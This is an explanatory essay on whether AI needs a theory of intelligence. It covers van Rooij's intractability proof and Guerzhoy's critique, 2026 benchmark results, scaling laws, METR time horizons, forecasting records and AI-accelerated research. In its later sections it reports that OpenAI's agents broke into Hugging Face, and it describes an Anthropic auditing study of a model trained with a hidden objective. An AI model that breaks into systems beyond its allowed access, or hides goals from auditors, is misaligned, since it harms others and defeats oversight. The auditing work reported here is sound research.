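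They imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia who receives perfect examples of human behaviour. Each consists of a situation s and something a person might do in it, b, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. She can draw as many pairs as she likes from a source D, and can use any learning method that exists now or that someone may invent later. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, which satisfies

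Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of those that are human-like in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. If 2 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, a random guess succeeds 0.2% of the time, and the program has to beat that by the margin ε(n). This margin can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than the inverse of some power of n. With a margin of 1/n², for example, a program for situations of 100 bits only has to beat chance by 0.01 percentage points. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time either, as long as her chance of success doesn't shrink too fast.

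Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some power of n. When n is 100, n² is 10,000, but 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. To show that Dr. Ingenia's problem is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance.

In Perfect-vs-Chance, someone supplies strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program can predict every label, or no short program can do noticeably better than tossing a coin. In the second case no short program is right more often than

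1/2 + 1/2^(nᶜ)

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If n is 400 and c is one half, the advantage over a coin is at most about one in a million. The task is to say which of the two cases is true.

This can be hard because the output of a short program can look random, as Turing found with his number program in Manchester. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable, under assumptions that most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved.

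Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method that solves her problem.
2. Give the method the labelled strings, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on new strings. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program does noticeably better than a coin, a short program must be able to predict every label. Otherwise, with high probability, none can.

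The tests don't take long. In 40,000 tosses of a coin, the share of heads typically differs from a half by about a quarter of a percentage point, so a program that is right 51% of the time would be easy to distinguish from guessing. Dr. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Hirahara showed that this is impossible under those assumptions, so she can't have such a method.

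According to the proof, finding a program that behaves like a person is slow, even if human thinking itself is fast. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system made in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human in casual tests but is wrong in exponentially many situations. They add that building a mind piece by piece can't help, because if the pieces could be built and combined quickly, the whole could be too.

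### What the theorem leaves out

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found a gap in the argument. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that D is introduced as the source of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any source that a computer can sample quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore show that for every fast learning method there is some source of examples on which it fails, but they need to show that every such method fails on human behaviour.

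The hard sources in the theorem may include scrambled codes that look nothing like human behaviour. Similarly, computer scientists have proved, under the same kind of assumption, that solving sudokus of arbitrary size is intractable, yet people solve the ones in newspapers. The proof depends on puzzles that may look nothing like those.

Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels of the photographs in ImageNet. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that a network can't learn to label these photographs, which networks have been able to do since 2012.

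A defender could reply that ImageNet photographs have a fixed size, whereas intractability concerns how difficulty increases as problems grow. But Guerzhoy also gives the example of judging whether an image is brighter or darker than medium grey on average. This is easy to learn for images of any size, yet by the same reasoning it would be intractable. The reply would also create a problem for van Rooij and colleagues, since human conversations have a limited length too, and a theorem about growth doesn't by itself establish how hard the problem is at any particular length.

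Learning methods work because real data have structure. A chess player's moves obey the rules of chess, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually belong to the same object. Image networks often have a layout that suits this relationship between pixels. Such a built-in preference, called an inductive bias, helps with photographs but would be useless if someone shuffled the pixels. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find the right inductive biases for human behaviour as a whole, but the theorem doesn't show that finding them is impossible.

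Van Rooij and colleagues might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes the hard cases. Guerzhoy replies that the task may become much easier to learn if the data include what people write along the way, and may become unnatural if they don't. For instance, no machine could learn to predict messages that someone enciphers with a secret random key, but neither could any other person, so this failure wouldn't make the machine less human-like.

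Gyges makes a similar objection less carefully in *Counting Arguments and AI*. Van Rooij and colleagues estimate that a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations, and Gyges treats this number as the core of their argument. He replies that nearly all of these situations would be nonsense, and autocorrect on a phone beats chance without checking every possible word. He is right that structure matters, but the proof depends on the connection with Perfect-vs-Chance. The large number only illustrates how quickly the possibilities multiply.

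Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machines can learn human-like behaviour. His criticism has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have replied in print.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) adds an argument from evolution. The Earth is a physical system that produced language users. If no physical process can feasibly produce them, then either a standard assumption of computer science is false or their appearance here was exponentially unlikely. He finds it easier to doubt the assumption. The unlikely event is less absurd than it sounds, though, because of a selection effect: only a planet where language users appeared has anyone to ask the question. Evolution also solved a different problem from Dr. Ingenia's, since it didn't have to imitate a species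 that already existed.

### The record up to late 2026

Because the proof is in doubt, researchers mostly need experiments to find out what trained systems can learn. Systems have recently improved very quickly on some hard tests.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI models scored about 0.5%. In July Claude Opus 5 scored about 30%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps track of. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair comparison and does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence.

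FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% when the set came out in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because Epoch had corrected errors and reduced the set from 50 problems to 43, but these changes can't account for most of the rise.

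The developers made these gains without a theory of intelligence, though they had theories of some parts of training and a great deal of experience. A high score on a test doesn't show that a system has every ability the test's designers had in mind, but research-level mathematics takes considerable skill.

AI agents have done less well at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave a similar result. Two papers are a small sample, and both models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

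Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that an intelligent system needs a world model, an internal model for predicting what will happen, including the results of its own actions. Guerzhoy reads this as a claim about learning. A large enough network could contain a world model, so the question is whether it can acquire one from text.

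LeCun objects to language models as a design. He told Rahimi in 2017 that inventions usually come before their theories, and nothing in his present view implies that a better system must wait for a theory of intelligence. If he is right, progress with language models will eventually stall, but engineers could still find the alternative by experiment. The models' recent gains count somewhat against him, although a model can get very good at mathematics and still be poor at predicting what happens when someone pulls a tablecloth from under a set of dishes.

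### Which versions survive?

Of Allen and Greaves's claims, the claim that smarter software requires a prior understanding of human thought has held up least well. Developers have built systems that write fluently and solve research-level problems, while scientists still can't explain how people do either. Allen and Greaves were right that neuroscience would progress slowly, and their prediction of no singularity by 2045 could still come true for other reasons.

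The argument is more plausible when limited to tasks where success is hard to score. Training needs some way to score what the system does. This is easy for many mathematics problems because someone can check the answer, but it is much harder to score whether a research question was worth asking. For tasks like that, developers may first need a better account of what counts as success, which is the top of Marr's three levels, but they would not need to know how the brain achieves it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested fit this pattern, since they could do the engineering but could not satisfy the authors. However, developers can also train a system on experts' judgements, and an expert can often recognise good work without having a theory of it.

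Deutsch's version is the hardest to test. He could say that a system that solves problems set by others still isn't creating new explanations. If a system did propose an important new scientific theory, that would count strongly against his claim that the philosophical breakthrough has to come first. But he also doubts that behaviour alone can show whether a program can create new explanations, and the more he relies on that doubt, the less we can infer from his argument about what machines will be able to do.

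Brooks's point that we don't know how far away advanced AI is still holds, because no one can derive from a theory how much work is left. It applies equally to predictions of three years and three hundred.

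## Forecasting AI progress without a theory of it

Forecasters can make predictions without a theory if they have a measured pattern to extend. Suppose a spring stretches by one centimetre for every newton of force, up to five newtons. Someone who knows nothing about metal can predict that a sixth newton will stretch it by another centimetre. But the measurements don't show how much force would ruin the spring, or whether a rubber band would behave the same way. Robert Hooke published this rule in 1678, long before physicists could explain it by the forces between atoms. Simon and colleagues list Hooke's law among the physical counterparts of deep learning's scaling laws.

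### What a scaling law predicts

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln p over a large amount of text, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻³, or about 5%.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss L falls as a power of the compute C that goes into training:

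L = aC⁻ᵇ

They measured b at about 0.05. Ten times as much compute then multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 0.89. A loss of 3 falls to 2.67, and the typical probability rises from 5% to 7%. To halve the loss, developers would need about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute.

The formula can't hold forever, because text is partly unpredictable, so the loss can never reach zero. Later versions add a constant to allow for this. Within their range, though, such curves can be very accurate. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much compute.

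A scaling law also assumes a particular way of training. Kaplan's team advised developers to use most of any extra compute to train larger networks. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the network. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, beat an earlier DeepMind model that had 280 billion and used about the same compute. A forecast that extended the old curve would have underestimated how well a model trained with that compute could perform.

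Predicting a model's loss is not enough to predict what the model will be able to do, partly because the loss is an average over tokens. Suppose the answers to sums make up one token in 10,000. If the probability a model gives to the right answers rises from 10% to almost 100%, the model has learned to add, but its loss falls by only 2.3/10,000, or 0.00023, which is too little to notice on the loss curve.

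Small improvements can also add up to a sudden change. Suppose a programming job takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 1% of such jobs (0.8²⁰). At 90% per step it finishes 12%, and at 99% it finishes 82%.

OpenAI predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, but it said that other abilities remained hard to predict. One was judging whether a bet had been wise, regardless of its outcome. Models had been getting worse at this as they got larger, but GPT-4 did very well.

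### METR's time horizons

Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities from its loss, so many forecasters extrapolate capabilities directly. Their favourite measure comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, called this measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

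METR times experts on software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to each model's results. The curve has roughly this form:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and k determines how steeply this chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of one hour means that the model has a 50% chance of success at tasks like the ones METR chose that take a person an hour. It doesn't mean that the model works for an hour, or that it can do half of all one-hour jobs.

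Horizons have grown roughly exponentially. If they double every d days, a one-hour horizon grows to 2^(365/d) hours after a year. METR (2026) published three doubling times in the same table in January, which differ only in the year the trend starts:

| Trend since | Doubling time | One-hour horizon after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 hours | 13 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 hours | 48 hours |
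| 2024 | 89 days | 17 hours | 302 hours |

A forecaster can't choose between the rows from the data alone. The last row is best if something changed permanently in 2024, but the first is safer if the recent speed is temporary. One possible cause of the faster progress is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Developers started with very little of it. If they raise its share of the compute from 1% to 50%, they increase it fifty-fold even without a larger budget, but after that it can grow little faster than the budget does. Using this reasoning to judge whether the speed will last already involves a little theory.

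The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. In January METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered its estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates covered mostly the same models.

The units have a further problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the rapid growth after GPT-4, which had a horizon of under 4 minutes. It can't explain the growth from one hour to more than five during 2025, which lies outside the easy range.

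### Why the recent values are unreliable

Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on 5 of those and estimated the times for the rest. The best models also succeed at most of the tasks, so a few results can change a model's estimated horizon a lot. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 61 hours. In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with these tasks.

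The required success rate also affects how fast progress seems. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, which came out two months earlier, but its 80% horizon was 70 minutes, compared with 66 for GPT-5.2. By these figures, which are uncertain, someone who wants to hand over work without checking it would have noticed almost no improvement.

METR's November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

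Figures from inside AI companies suggest shorter horizons on real work than test scores do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates that its agents succeeded without help at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Ramez Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons that forecasters derive from test scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

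Part of the difference comes from how METR measures time. Its testers are skilled programmers, but someone who already knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. The company figures have weaknesses too. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents succeeded and estimated how long people would have taken. Employees may also give better models harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. Naam is still right that a horizon on METR's tasks is a poor estimate of how much of a researcher's job a model can take over.

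### How the forecasts have fared

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts said 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One missed forecast is weak evidence, but both groups also underestimated scores on several standard tests. In 2026 the institute judged from recent test results that the typical member of its current expert panel was still expecting too little progress.

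People who follow the trends closely have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought it plausible that horizons would reach eight hours by August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported that they hadn't. GPT-5's horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. For 2026, he expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR has since estimated that one company is improving its models about twice as fast as before.

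In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend suggested a little under 20, but she went higher in case progress had sped up. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had come out with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her software forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

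The most famous forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research and far surpass people by the end of 2027. Early results were behind schedule. In a LessWrong discussion, *tdko's Shortform* (2025), one commenter noted that models were at 75% on a coding test where the scenario required 85% by the end of August. Another pointed out that the scenario's fastest curve had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Models missed that target, but according to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only a few months late.

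The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. By November 2026, thezvi thought AI's effect on the speed of research was several months ahead of the scenario. Naam says the scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks by a factor of more than 100. All three could be right, because they are assessing different quantities. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo now says the "intelligence explosion" seems likely to happen in 2027 "after all".

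### What would a theory add?

With a theory, forecasters could predict where a trend should stop. Someone who extrapolated the rising efficiency of Cornish steam engines in 1840 would eventually have predicted engines that did more work than Carnot's formula allows for the heat they used. No one has a comparable formula for language models, so forecasters can only guess whether the models' time horizons will level off at a day, at a year, or not at all.

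It could also connect one capability with another. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed in 2025 that an AI agent may have the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its success rate would then be

p = 2^(−t/h)

and its 80% horizon would be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a model would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about 10 minutes. Testers would otherwise need a huge number of trials to measure such a high success rate.

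This simple theory fits the latest figures poorly. It predicts an 80% horizon of about 3.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but METR's estimate is 70 minutes, with an upper limit of 170. The estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are also lower than predicted, though within the margin of error. Perhaps some tasks are hard for reasons other than their length. The theory is still useful because researchers can find out where it goes wrong.

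But even good theories don't always give good forecasts. Seismologists know that moving plates build up strain in the Earth's crust, yet they can't say on what day an earthquake will happen. In 2023 Google DeepMind trained a network on 39 years of past weather, and it beat the leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of the measures tested, up to ten days ahead. Physics still helped, because meteorologists had used physical models to reconstruct the past weather. A measured regularity can therefore predict better than a theory as long as the future resembles the data, and a theory is most useful when the future is different.

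AI progress also depends on people's decisions. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. A complete theory of training would not have predicted the pause. So although the lack of a theory is a good reason to give wide ranges, forecasters would still need them if they had a complete theory.

### Can interpretability catch up by 2027?

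Some forecasts concern the gap between building AI and understanding it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to be able to reliably detect most model problems using interpretability by 2027. He feared that very powerful AI might arrive before researchers could inspect it properly.

Some evidence supported his optimism. That year Anthropic deliberately trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, without its weights or training data. But the successful teams also studied the model's behaviour and training data, so interpretability doesn't fully explain their success. The teams were also looking for a single fault that they knew was there.

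Published methods have improved since, but they are still far from Amodei's goal, because both Lindsey and colleagues' diagrams and Gurnee and colleagues' newer method miss a great deal. Researchers would also struggle to check whether they had found "most model problems", because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems. Developers could plant many different faults and count how many a separate team detects, though planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

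If "by 2027" means the start of the year, Amodei's goal will almost certainly not be met. Even by the end of 2027 it looks unlikely, unless AI systems greatly speed up the work.

### When AI systems do the research

AI systems already do some of the work of improving AI. From August to October 2026, METR researchers worked inside Anthropic and examined its internal data. They estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure is 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

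Outsiders can't check the explanation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speedup could help others go faster too. That may be a good reason, but it means forecasters can see the trend but not the best evidence about its cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain much of it.

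Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls, where they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence. Both figures could still be roughly right. If half of the work can't go faster, for example because people are waiting for training runs to finish, then doing the other half 12 times as fast makes the whole only about 1.85 times as fast (1/(0.5 + 0.5/12)).

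OpenAI's figures need similar care. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reported in September that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as three days of research output, but the figure measures how long agents run, whether or not they achieve anything. A person still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. By October the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

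People also still supply most of the ideas. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's specialists in the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind the company's newest models. Some who worked on the earlier stages said they had developed ideas with an AI agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones.

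This could widen the gap between building and understanding. Makers already lack product knowledge, and they may also lose some of their process knowledge if agents start to choose the data and training methods. At OpenAI, researchers now ask their colleagues for technical help less often, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. Using agents saves time, but a researcher who accepts an agent's fix may never learn what was wrong. Experienced researchers could end up like the newcomers in Rahimi's complaint, who saw only systems that worked as if by magic.

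Even if AI speeds up invention and explanation equally, the gap between them could grow. If developers adopt 20 new methods a year and researchers explain 10, the number of unexplained methods grows by 10 a year. If both groups become twice as fast, it grows by 20 a year.

On the other hand, AI could speed up explanation more. Nanda and colleagues laboriously analyzed one small network. Agents could repeat that analysis on thousands of others and test many explanations automatically. OpenAI hopes an automated researcher will also work on safety, though it admits that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

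A person would still have to be able to follow the explanation, and someone would have to decide which explanations were worth testing. Current models seem poor at making that decision. In METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. As long as agents are better at raising scores than at working out what to measure, they will probably widen the gap between building and understanding.
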